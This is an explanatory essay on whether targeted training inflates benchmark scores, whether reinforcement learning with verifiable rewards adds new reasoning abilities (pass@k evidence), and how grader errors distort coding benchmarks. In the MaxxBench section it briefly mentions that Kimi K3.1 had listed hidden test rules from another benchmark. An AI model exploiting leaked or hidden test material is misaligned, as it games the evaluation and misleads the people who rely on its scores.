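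Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a similar argument in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He wanted to explain why models did so well on hard tests but had less economic effect than those results suggested. He described a model that introduced a second bug when asked to fix the first, then brought back the first when asked to fix the second.

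Part of Sutskever's explanation is that reinforcement learning forces developers to choose what to train on. In pretraining they could use all the text they had, but for reinforcement learning they have to design each environment (a set of tasks with a way of checking the results), and there are endless possibilities. Developers want good scores on launch day, so they ask what training would help with the tests. Sutskever thinks this happens inadvertently. It would matter less if models generalised well, but he thinks they generalise much worse than people do.

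Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorises all the techniques. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. "The models are much more like the first student, but even more," Sutskever replied. His reason was that developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

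These are opinions, though both men know the field well. Neither names a laboratory or a benchmark, and Sutskever introduces his account of how companies build environments with "from what I hear". The analogy also doesn't explain what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. When Patel asked, Sutskever said only that some people have the "it" factor. Patel suggested that pretraining may already have given the model its 10,000 hours.

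Researchers can test this argument. If training on tasks similar to a benchmark's explains much of a model's score, the model's advantage should shrink as tasks become less similar to the benchmark's, even within mathematics or programming.

### Practice questions against the test itself

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, started by asking how much a model would gain from training on the actual test questions instead of similar ones. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's official training questions and another copy, the oracle, on its test questions. Then they gave both copies the test. The Oracle Performance Gap is

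OPG = (P_oracle − P_practice) / P_oracle

where P_oracle and P_practice are the two copies' pass@1 scores. On GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 87.98% after training on the test and 87.04% after training on the practice questions. The gap is (87.98 − 87.04) / 87.98, or 1.07%.

The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, trained with GRPO. HeadQA is a set of questions from Spanish medical exams, and DeepScaler is a collection of about 40,000 contest problems, not the model DeepScaleR.

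| Benchmark | Before training | 10% of practice questions | All practice questions | Test questions | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 73.6% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 88.8% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7% | 42.1% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% |
| HeadQA | 52.2% | 72.9% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% |

Training on the test questions brought almost no extra benefit. The gap between models that had seen the questions and models that hadn't also stayed below 2% when Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried a Llama model, another reinforcement learning algorithm, other kinds of question and other sampling settings. They conclude that these benchmarks can no longer show whether a model generalises, because its score is nearly the same whether or not it has seen the questions.

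The result shows that holding back some of a benchmark's questions doesn't protect it against targeted training, since a developer doesn't need the real questions if it can get the full benefit by training on others of the same type.

The small gap is much weaker evidence about whether the skill is narrow, because a model could have one whether it had learned mathematics thoroughly from the practice questions or had only learned to lay out its answers properly. On three of the four benchmarks, training on a tenth of the practice questions gave the 7-billion-parameter model at least 90% of its gain from the full set. That looks more like adjusting to a type of task than building up knowledge question by question, and it fits the finding by Shao's group that RLVR can amplify habits the model already has.

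A small gap also depends on reinforcement learning being bad at memorising. The paper treats the oracle as an upper bound on what memorisation could achieve, but after five passes through the MATH test questions, the oracle still got 26% of them wrong. A model that had stored the answers would get nearly all of them right. Storing answers is difficult with GRPO because the model learns nothing from a question if all its attempts fail.

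Chen, Zhang and colleagues contrast these results with imitation training, where the gap on MATH was 35% for the larger model. The comparison is weak because imitation training lowered scores so much that even the copy trained on the test questions scored 64.2%, below the 68.8% of the model before training. Across all four benchmarks and both model sizes, only one of the eight copies trained by imitation on the test questions beat the model it started from.

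The formula also makes some shortfalls look small, because it divides by the oracle's whole score instead of by its gain. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 83.02% on GSM8K before training. The oracle gained 4.96 points and the practice-trained copy gained 4.02, so the copy missed about 19% of the oracle's gain, although its OPG is only 1.07%.

### Moving away from the practice questions

The same paper has three stress tests, which bear more directly on what Karpathy and Sutskever said.

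For the distance test, Chen, Zhang and colleagues used a program that turns each problem's text into a list of numbers, so that problems with similar content end up close together. They trained on the 2,000 problems, out of about 45,000, that were closest to the centre of one cluster. They divided the rest into five equal groups by distance from that training set and drew 80 test problems from each.

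| Change in score after training | Nearest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-billion-parameter model | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0 | −1.0 | −3.75 |
| 7-billion-parameter model | +7.25 | +6.5 | +5.0 | +1.25 | −2.5 |

The paper emphasises the losses in the last column, which it calls a performance inversion, but with 80 problems a loss of 2.5 points is two problems, well within ordinary noise. The steady decline from left to right in both models is better evidence. The larger model kept most of its gain through the third group, so the training helped with problems somewhat different from those it had practised on before the benefit faded. This is roughly what Karpathy's picture of spikes predicts, although the experiment used a deliberately narrow training set and laboratories train on far more varied ones.

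For the difficulty test, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sort mathematics problems into five levels. They trained a separate copy of each model on each level and tested every copy on a balanced set. The untrained small model solved 22.5% of the hardest problems, the copy trained on the easiest problems solved 32.5%, and the copy trained on the hardest solved 47.5%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues take the gap between the two trained copies to mean that easy practice doesn't carry over to hard problems, but it seems to have helped the small model somewhat. The larger model's scores, in the same order, were 50%, 50% and 52.5%. The scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40 problems per level, too few to interpret such differences. The researchers also used scores on this same test to choose which saved version of each copy to report.

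The most dramatic result comes from problems with a changed rule, on which the larger model scored 41.2%, compared with 74.8% on ordinary problems, and the smaller model scored 36.0%, compared with 64.2%. One of them puts addition and subtraction before multiplication and division, and asks for the value of (3x − 2) / (x − 2) at x = 0. Under the new rule, the top is 3 × (0 − 2) = −6 and the bottom is −2, so the answer is 3. The trained model used the normal order and answered 1.

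Both models clearly tend to fall back on familiar rules, but reinforcement learning may not be the cause. The paper doesn't report how the models did on the altered problems before that training. They had already read huge amounts of ordinary mathematics by then and may have failed just as often. Flawed problems account for a little of the drop. Gemini wrote the altered problems, and three doctoral students who checked 50 of them judged about 5% unsolvable under the new rule.

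### Altered coding tasks

These experiments used small models that academics had trained. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, provides evidence about products that people use. It is an altered version of DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks from the company Datacurve. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmark results, Datacurve limited contamination by writing the tasks from scratch and never submitting the solutions to the projects concerned.

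Developers have an obvious reason to target DeepSWE. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its general intelligence index and its coding index. A model that improves on DeepSWE's 113 tasks therefore raises its score in two public rankings.

Lo and Lo changed the requirements or starting code for 89 of the tasks and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. One change required lowercase file names. Many agents scored much lower on the altered tasks. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison for two models in their own harness, with four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one.

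| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Fall | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points | 82% |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points | 81% |

Chance probably doesn't explain the falls. Even if the two sets of tasks were unrelated and each model had tried every task only once, the standard error of each fall would be just under 7 points. The actual error is smaller because each altered task is paired with an original and the models made several attempts. The 2.5-point difference between the two falls is too small to be meaningful.

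A more serious alternative is that the altered tasks are harder, since each may contain one more thing to get wrong. If the change caused 18% of otherwise successful attempts to fail, DeepSeek's score would drop from 75.8% to about 62% and Kimi's from 83.8% to about 69%, almost exactly as observed, even without any special training on DeepSWE. The calculation doesn't show that this happened, but the replication doesn't rule it out, because it included no comparison model known not to have practised on such tasks and no programmers attempted both versions.

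Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives a sense of how far scores fall when tasks become harder. It is a new version of a benchmark that tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, and its grading is stricter.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
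| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points | 80% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 points | 52% |

The falls on MaxxBench are within this range. But Lo and Lo meant their changes to be small, while Cognition set out to make its tasks much bigger, so a similar fall is more surprising on MaxxBench. How surprising it is depends on the changes, since a requirement about file names is a much smaller burden than 89% more code.

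The FrontierCode results also show why uneven drops in scores are hard to interpret. All six models were within 8 points of each other on version 1.1, but they were up to 22 points apart on version 2.0, where SWE-2 fell from third place to last. Some developers may have trained on tasks that resembled the older version, or the models may always have differed in how well they handle large changes, and the older tasks were too small to show it. Cognition changed the tasks' size, variety and grading all at once, so we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

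MaxxBench also can't distinguish a model that practised on similar tasks from one that memorised leaked solutions, because both would do worse when a requirement changed. The distinction matters for Kimi K3.1, which had listed hidden test rules from another benchmark. A better experiment would also make some tasks easier, for instance by dropping a requirement, because a lower score on those tasks could not be due to added difficulty.

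There is still little other evidence that targeted training on coding benchmarks transfers poorly. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites Shibaev and colleagues, who found that optimising for one coding benchmark gave only limited improvement on others. The paper compares the kinds of code change that different benchmarks require, which may help explain poor transfer, but it doesn't claim to establish the cause.

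### When practice becomes ability

In his interview with Sutskever, Patel suggested that if practising for programming contests doesn't give a model good judgment about a real codebase, developers can add training environments that reward that judgment. As these environments cover more kinds of work, training for the tests differs less from training for the job. A medical student who has practised on every kind of case a hospital sees is a well-trained doctor, even if the aim was to pass the exam.

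How much this matters depends on whether training on a new set of tasks helps only with closely similar ones. If so, developers would need to anticipate everything users might ask for, and a model would be weak at anything they overlooked. Patel's alternative to his first suggestion was that researchers could look for a way of learning in which practice at one task improves performance on another, instead of adding more environments. The distance test supports a position between purely local improvement and general transfer, since the larger model improved on problems well beyond those closest to its training set.

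Results on new questions also suggest that at least some of the gain from targeted practice reflects real ability. DeepScaleR had trained on thousands of contest problems, which is about as targeted as practice for AIME can be, yet its gain held up on AIME 2025, whose questions could not have leaked. On MaxxBench, DeepSeek and Kimi completed 62.5% and 68.0% of tasks that Lo and Lo had just altered. Even if targeted practice explains the whole drop from their original scores, both models kept over 80% of those scores.

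Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, tested seven models on 100 newly written programming tasks from 87 open-source projects. A typical request is 148 words long, and the reference solution changes a median of 471 lines. Claude Opus 5.5 earned 67.3% of the available credit, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was one of three models that scored 32 to 34%. DeepSeek's much higher score of 75.8% on DeepSWE does not show benchmaxxing, because the two benchmarks have different grading rules and Pigott chose the final tasks for being difficult for current models, which lowers scores whatever the models practised on. But Opus 5.5's strong result is hard to explain by practice on these particular tasks, since they were newly written.

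New tasks like these protect well against leaks but less well against training on similar tasks. Pigott published 24 of the 100 tasks, with their graders, and kept 76 private. A developer can learn from the 24 what the other 76 look like.

### Giving every model the same practice

It is hard to stop developers from training models for a benchmark, so testers could instead give every model the same training for it before comparing them. Moritz Hardt and several colleagues have developed this idea.

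Suppose model A scores 60% on a medical benchmark and model B scores 68%, but B's developer had trained it on many exam-style medical questions. A tester then fine-tunes both models on the same 5,000 practice questions. A rises to 76%, but B, which had less left to learn from such questions, reaches only 72%. B's original lead came from its earlier practice, and A is the better model to build on.

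Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used this adjustment to compare older and newer language models on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. Before the adjustment, newer models scored higher than older ones of the same scale, and high scores seemed to emerge suddenly once models were large enough. After equal fine-tuning, old and new models followed the same scaling law, the curve that relates a model's scale to its score, which suggests that much of the newer models' advantage came from better preparation for the benchmark. The sudden jumps also largely disappeared, and accuracy began to rise in much smaller models.

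Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, which made 1,464 fine-tuned models, and checked whether the benchmarks then ranked the models in the same order. Their measure is Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

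Kendall's τ is 1 if two benchmarks rank all the models in the same order and 0 if they agree on only half the pairs of models. Without the extra training, the average τ between benchmarks was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed about which of two models was better roughly 76% of the time. With the extra training, the average τ rose to 0.76, which means agreement on about 88% of pairs of models. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

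A single factor accounted for 70% of the variation in scores before the extra training and 86% after it. Models that scored higher on this factor also tended to have been pretrained with more computation. These results suggest that much of the models' apparent specialisation, such as one being good at science questions and another at language questions, came from differences in what they had been trained on.

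To check whether the fine-tuning itself had made the models more alike, Zhang and colleagues ranked the base models by how well they predicted new text from 2025 before any fine-tuning. This ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78, so the fine-tuning seems to have revealed an existing difference. For models with chat training, the agreement was only 0.51, because that training changes how well a model predicts ordinary text.

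The improvement is large, but some of the remaining agreement is easy to achieve because the models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any sensible test will rank the largest above the smallest. Agreement might be lower among models of similar ability, which are the ones buyers usually have to choose between.

The method also requires practice questions, which many newer benchmarks don't provide, and permission to fine-tune, which some companies don't readily give for their commercial models. It measures what a model could do after fine-tuning, but most users use the model without fine-tuning it. For them, B's 68% is the relevant score, provided their questions resemble the benchmark's.

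How well equal practice would work for reasoning models is unknown. The 61 models are ordinary base and chat models, most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the extra training used imitation instead of reinforcement learning. Equal practice removes a head start only if a model that has already had plenty of practice gains little from more. Encouragingly, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that a tenth of the practice questions was usually enough for most of the gain, but they used small models and short answers. If a laboratory has spent months training a model on coding environments, a tester would need a similar budget to give rival models the same preparation.

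## Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

RLVR often raises pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, even on questions that could not have leaked. The model may have learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may just succeed more often on problems it already solved occasionally.

Gains from random rewards are consistent with the view that reinforcement learning brings out abilities the base model already has, because random rewards don't depend on whether an answer is correct. To test whether this is also true of ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), researchers have given the base model many attempts at each problem. If it sometimes succeeds, solving that problem is not a new ability. Researchers have disagreed about the results since April 2025.

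### Estimating pass@k

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Testers don't know p, so they make n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where k is at most n, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct one. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three contain no correct attempt, so pass@3 is 53%. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. This estimator is unbiased, which means that over many repeats of the test it averages out to the true value. Putting c/n into the simpler formula in place of p gives 49% here, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

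Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 10% of attempts. After training, it solves six of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other four.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
| 2 | 19% | 59% |
| 4 | 34% | 60% |
| 8 | 57% | 60% |
| 9 | 61% | 60% |
| 32 | 97% | 60% |

Pass@1 rises more than fivefold, although the model has gained no new problem and lost four. The base model leads from k = 9.

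### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models by comparing open ones before and after RLVR in three domains.

| Domain | Starting models | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
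| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

The base and trained versions of each model got the same prompt and typically 128, 256 or 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On AIME 2024, one trained model led by nearly 30 points with one attempt but fell behind with more. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. The code and image benchmarks showed the same pattern.

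Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Of about 50 consecutive LiveCodeBench problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model 20, including one the base model had missed. The researchers concluded that RLVR makes a model better at sampling solutions it already has but narrows the range of problems it can solve. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than its base model at every k, so learning from a stronger model's solutions seems to have widened the range of problems it could solve.

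Their own training runs support a milder conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell by 0.8 points, or about seven problems, which could be chance. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by only 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by another 4.4. On MATH-500, pass@256 first rose from 96.2% to 97.2%, then fell to 95.4%. By the end, the model had trained on each of the 2,000 problems almost 30 times, so some of the drop in pass@256 may come from training too long on a small set. Still, these runs don't suggest that the model became able to solve many new problems.

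### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

Pass@k counts a correct final answer however the model got it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random each time would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts, and would solve about 19 of the 30 problems on average. A language model doesn't guess evenly over all thousand numbers, but a high pass@1024 on AIME is still weak evidence of mathematical ability unless someone reads the solutions.

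For GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning in every solution with a correct answer. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, which left 18. The base model had a sound solution for five of the six hard problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. Lucky guesses therefore don't seem to account for most of the hard problems the base model solved, although the AIME check covers very few problems.

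Judging whether reasoning is sound is also difficult. Yue and colleagues print two of the base model's AIME solutions as examples of correct reasoning. In one problem, 900 residents own up to four kinds of item, and the task is to find how many own all four. The model uses the right formula but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, so it still gets the correct answer, 73.

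Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. It uses the same estimator, but c counts only attempts with correct reasoning and a correct answer. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, one of the trained models in the earlier study. The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every k up to 1,024 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was especially large on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model's training data cutoff.

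Rewarding only the answer can still improve a model's reasoning. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts reason correctly and 90% of those reach the right answer, while 20% of the flawed attempts get there by luck. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.41. Correctly reasoned attempts average 0.49 above that and flawed ones 0.21 below, so training favours correct reasoning. This works only if the model already reasons correctly some of the time, so the improvement is also consistent with training that only makes existing solutions more common.

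The AIME results are therefore the more important evidence, but they depend on the judge's accuracy. Wen and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters to check each solution several times, and they confirmed some of its judgments on hard problems by hand. The judge may still have been more lenient toward the trained model's tidier solutions. The trained model's advantage was also less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon found sound solutions, and it had no advantage on Minerva. Wen and colleagues point out that Minerva has many physics problems and free-form answers, while DAPO's training used only math problems with whole-number answers. Lucky guesses can't easily explain Yue and colleagues' code results either, since a program has to pass every test.

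### Longer training on more kinds of task

Another reply is that the early experiments stopped too soon. NVIDIA's ProRL, published in May 2025, trained a small model for much longer on a wider mix of tasks and periodically reset the reference model, which limits how far the trained model can drift. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), an overview of the field, the range of problems the model could solve kept growing on some hard coding tasks and some unfamiliar tasks but plateaued on others. Wen and colleagues report that the ProRL team also acknowledged some losses in pass@k.

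A follow-up paper, *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), took a model with 1.5 billion parameters whose performance had levelled off after 3,000 training steps on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and logic puzzles, and trained it further with 512 attempts per problem instead of 16. GRPO-style training learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 15% with 16 attempts and over 99% with 512.

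After about 123 hours of this training, the mathematics score had risen from 61.7% to 62.9%, while continuing the old recipe for 134 hours raised it only to 62.0%. The gains on code and puzzles were also between one and two points. These are average scores, not pass@k at a large k, so they show that the model could improve past the plateau but not whether it could solve problems it couldn't solve before. Yue and colleagues had also trained with more attempts, 32 instead of 8, and found that pass@k improved slightly but the base model still scored higher at large k.

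### Building new skills from old ones

With ordinary benchmarks, nobody outside the developer knows what the base model was trained on. Several groups have therefore built artificial tasks in which they control what the model learns before reinforcement learning begins.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used functions that alter strings of letters and have meaningless names such as func_16. A model first learned what each function does. Reinforcement learning then taught it to apply one function to the output of another, in combinations it had not seen. The skill extended to chains of more than two functions, and to a different task whose basic skills the model already had. Imitation training on the same data had neither effect. According to a summary of the paper, as the number of attempts (k) grew, the starting model caught up with the trained one on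 single functions and nearly did so on pairs, but stayed well behind on chains of three or more. Yuan and colleagues argue that pass@k shows no new ability only on tasks where the starting model already does well with enough attempts.

Practising the functions separately did not teach the model to combine them. Similarly, in *OMEGA* (2025), models that learned pairs of mathematical skills separately through reinforcement learning almost always failed when a problem needed both. Results were better in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which tested a model on programs that simulate moving objects. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 60–70% of problems in some combinations of motion it had not practised, up from almost none. It still solved almost no problems that required a qualitatively new kind of motion.

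Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, varied the difficulty of the problems used in reinforcement learning. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems of 2 to 10 steps, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems of up to 20 steps, by as much as 42 points. Training on much easier or much harder problems did not reliably raise pass@128. Standard mathematics benchmarks resemble the problems of 2 to 10 steps, since pretraining data contains a great deal of similar material, so the negative results of Yue and colleagues may partly reflect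 the choice of test.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) gives the most detailed look at how a new method arises. It studies a small model that simplifies strings of letters by known rules. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another might turn "bc" into "a". During GRPO, the model began to turn "bae" directly into "a", a valid shortcut that combines both rules and had never appeared in its training data. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the trained model solved such problems within 16 attempts.

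The researchers then repeated the experiment by training Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. At four increasing levels of difficulty, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. On seven of nine circuits, the trained model also correctly used a shortcut that training had never required.

These problems were hard because a limit on answer length left no room for the step-by-step method. The base model might have solved many of them with more room. Reinforcement learning therefore added a shorter method, not the ability to solve problems that were unsolvable in principle. Still, it did more than change how often the model gave solutions that it already produced at a practical rate.

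The controlled studies reach different conclusions about how much a model must have learned before reinforcement learning can add new abilities. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to longer chains only if earlier training had included some two-part examples. Without those examples it brought no improvement, although the model had all the separate skills. *Select and Improve* notes that this result is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

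In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) offers an explanation based on measuring whether the base model has each separate skill and whether it ever produces a complete solution in a feasible number of attempts.

- If it has the skills and sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning makes those solutions more common.
- If it has the skills but almost never produces a complete solution, learning to combine them is possible but may never start, because no attempt earns a reward.
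- If it lacks some of the skills, it probably needs other training first.

In Qu's experiments with three small models, some that had mastered every separate skill learned nothing from reinforcement learning because they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples was enough for them to start learning. If this explanation is right, Yuan's model presumably combined functions by chance often enough to earn some early rewards, while the model in *Select and Improve* did not.

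### The dispute in 2026

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling pass@k on ordinary mathematics can hide real gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tracked which problems it could solve. It became able to solve some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but lost the ability to solve a larger number. If a model gains 5 problems and loses 12, the benchmark shows only a net loss of 7.

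Their explanation is that the model makes eight attempts at each problem during training, and if even one succeeds, it will almost certainly solve that problem within 256 attempts. More training on that problem therefore can't add to the problems the model can solve. It does keep concentrating the model's output on the solutions it already produces most often, which can leave it unable to solve other problems. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training set, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

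When the researchers trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Standard GRPO provides no training signal on such problems, but their version penalises every wrong attempt, which pushes the model towards other responses. A full method based on this idea raised pass@1 on four benchmarks by 2.5 to 12.7 points. Pass@256 stayed within half a point of the base model's on three of them and rose from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, which is three more problems out of 30. These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning need not reduce the range of problems a model can solve, but much weaker evidence that it expands that range.

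*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. In its experiments, models changed little internally during RLVR and improved mainly on easy problems. Learning hard problems could extend the models' abilities but would also make them forget easier problems.

Other recent work supports the sceptics. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), training changed which answers a model gave but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's report, describes a base model that solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The team cancelled a longer training run because of this result, but it had not tried ProRL's recipe and accepts that such a recipe might give different results.

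Where model sizes are known, the experiments described here used models with at most 32 billion parameters, either open models or ones the researchers trained from scratch. Most of the evidence that reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve comes from the smaller models or from artificial tasks. The leading commercial models have had far more reinforcement learning, on far more varied tasks. That variety might help them solve problems they otherwise couldn't, as ProRL suggests, but better pretraining also leaves less for reinforcement learning to add. Results from a 7-billion-parameter model aren't enough to determine which effect is larger in the commercial models.

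### What pass@k says about a score on a leaderboard

A comparison of pass@k is most informative when a trained model solves a problem within a few attempts and its base model fails in a thousand. If the reasoning is sound and the problem was not in the training data, this is strong evidence that training brought the problem within practical reach. If the base model also finds a sound solution, the ability is not new, though one success in a thousand attempts may not be enough to call it an ability, since we would not say that a student who succeeded that rarely could solve the problem.

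Pass@k can't prove that a base model is unable to solve a problem. A model that fails 1,024 times could still have a success rate of almost 0.3%. In principle, a language model gives some probability to nearly any text, including the right solution, so an ability can only be called new relative to a given number of attempts. Pass@k also doesn't distinguish a solution from a guess or a memorised answer, which matters for AIME 2024 and MATH-500 because Qwen models had seen many of the questions.

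Leaderboards usually give a score for the finished model but not for its base model, so readers can't tell which kind of improvement raised the score. This hardly matters to someone who asks a question once and uses the answer, because a model that is right 54% of the time is far more useful to them than one that is right 10% of the time.

Losing the ability to solve a problem occasionally matters more to someone who can check answers automatically and try again. In the experiments of Chen, Zheng and colleagues, ordinary GRPO raised pass@1 on MATH-500 from 64.5% to 77.5%. With four attempts, the trained model was still slightly ahead of the original, at 84.6% against 83.8%, but with eight it was behind, at 86.6% against 88.2%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes the same point about systems that search through many candidate solutions, since they gain most on problems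 that a model rarely solves, and RLVR can make the model lose those problems.

The distinction also affects what to expect from the next model. If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more reliable, the base model's pass@k at a large k is roughly an upper limit, and scores should level off as pass@1 approaches it. Further progress would have to come from better pretraining or from learning from a stronger model. If training can build new methods out of old skills, as it did with the letter strings and logic circuits, scores can rise past that limit.

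## What automatic graders miss and what they wrongly reject

Pass@1 and pass@k both count correct attempts, so both depend on a grader that can recognise one. Accepting a wrong solution makes the score too high, and rejecting a right one makes it too low. If a model really solves a share s of the tasks, its measured score is

m = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a

where r is the share of right solutions that the grader rejects and a is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. Suppose r is 10% and a is 20%.

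| Really solved | Right and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 16% | 34% |
| 50% | 45% | 10% | 55% |
| 70% | 63% | 6% | 69% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 1% | 86.5% |

For a model that solves 70% of the tasks, the grader's mistakes almost cancel out, so the score looks accurate even though the grader is wrong about 13 tasks in every 100. The weakest model gains 14 points and the strongest loses 8.5, which makes the models look more alike than they are. Wrong rejections lower the scores of strong models the most, because most of their submissions are correct.

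The formula assumes that the grader makes each kind of mistake at the same rate for every model. This was probably not true on SWE-bench Verified, because some models had seen the answers.

### Correct fixes that fail the tests

Every SWE-bench task comes from a change that a project's maintainers accepted. That change, called the reference patch, came with tests, which the benchmark uses to grade models' solutions. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the change, but not the tests. The programmers who wrote the tests wanted to check one particular change and had no reason to allow for other solutions.

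OpenAI tried to remove unfair tasks when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

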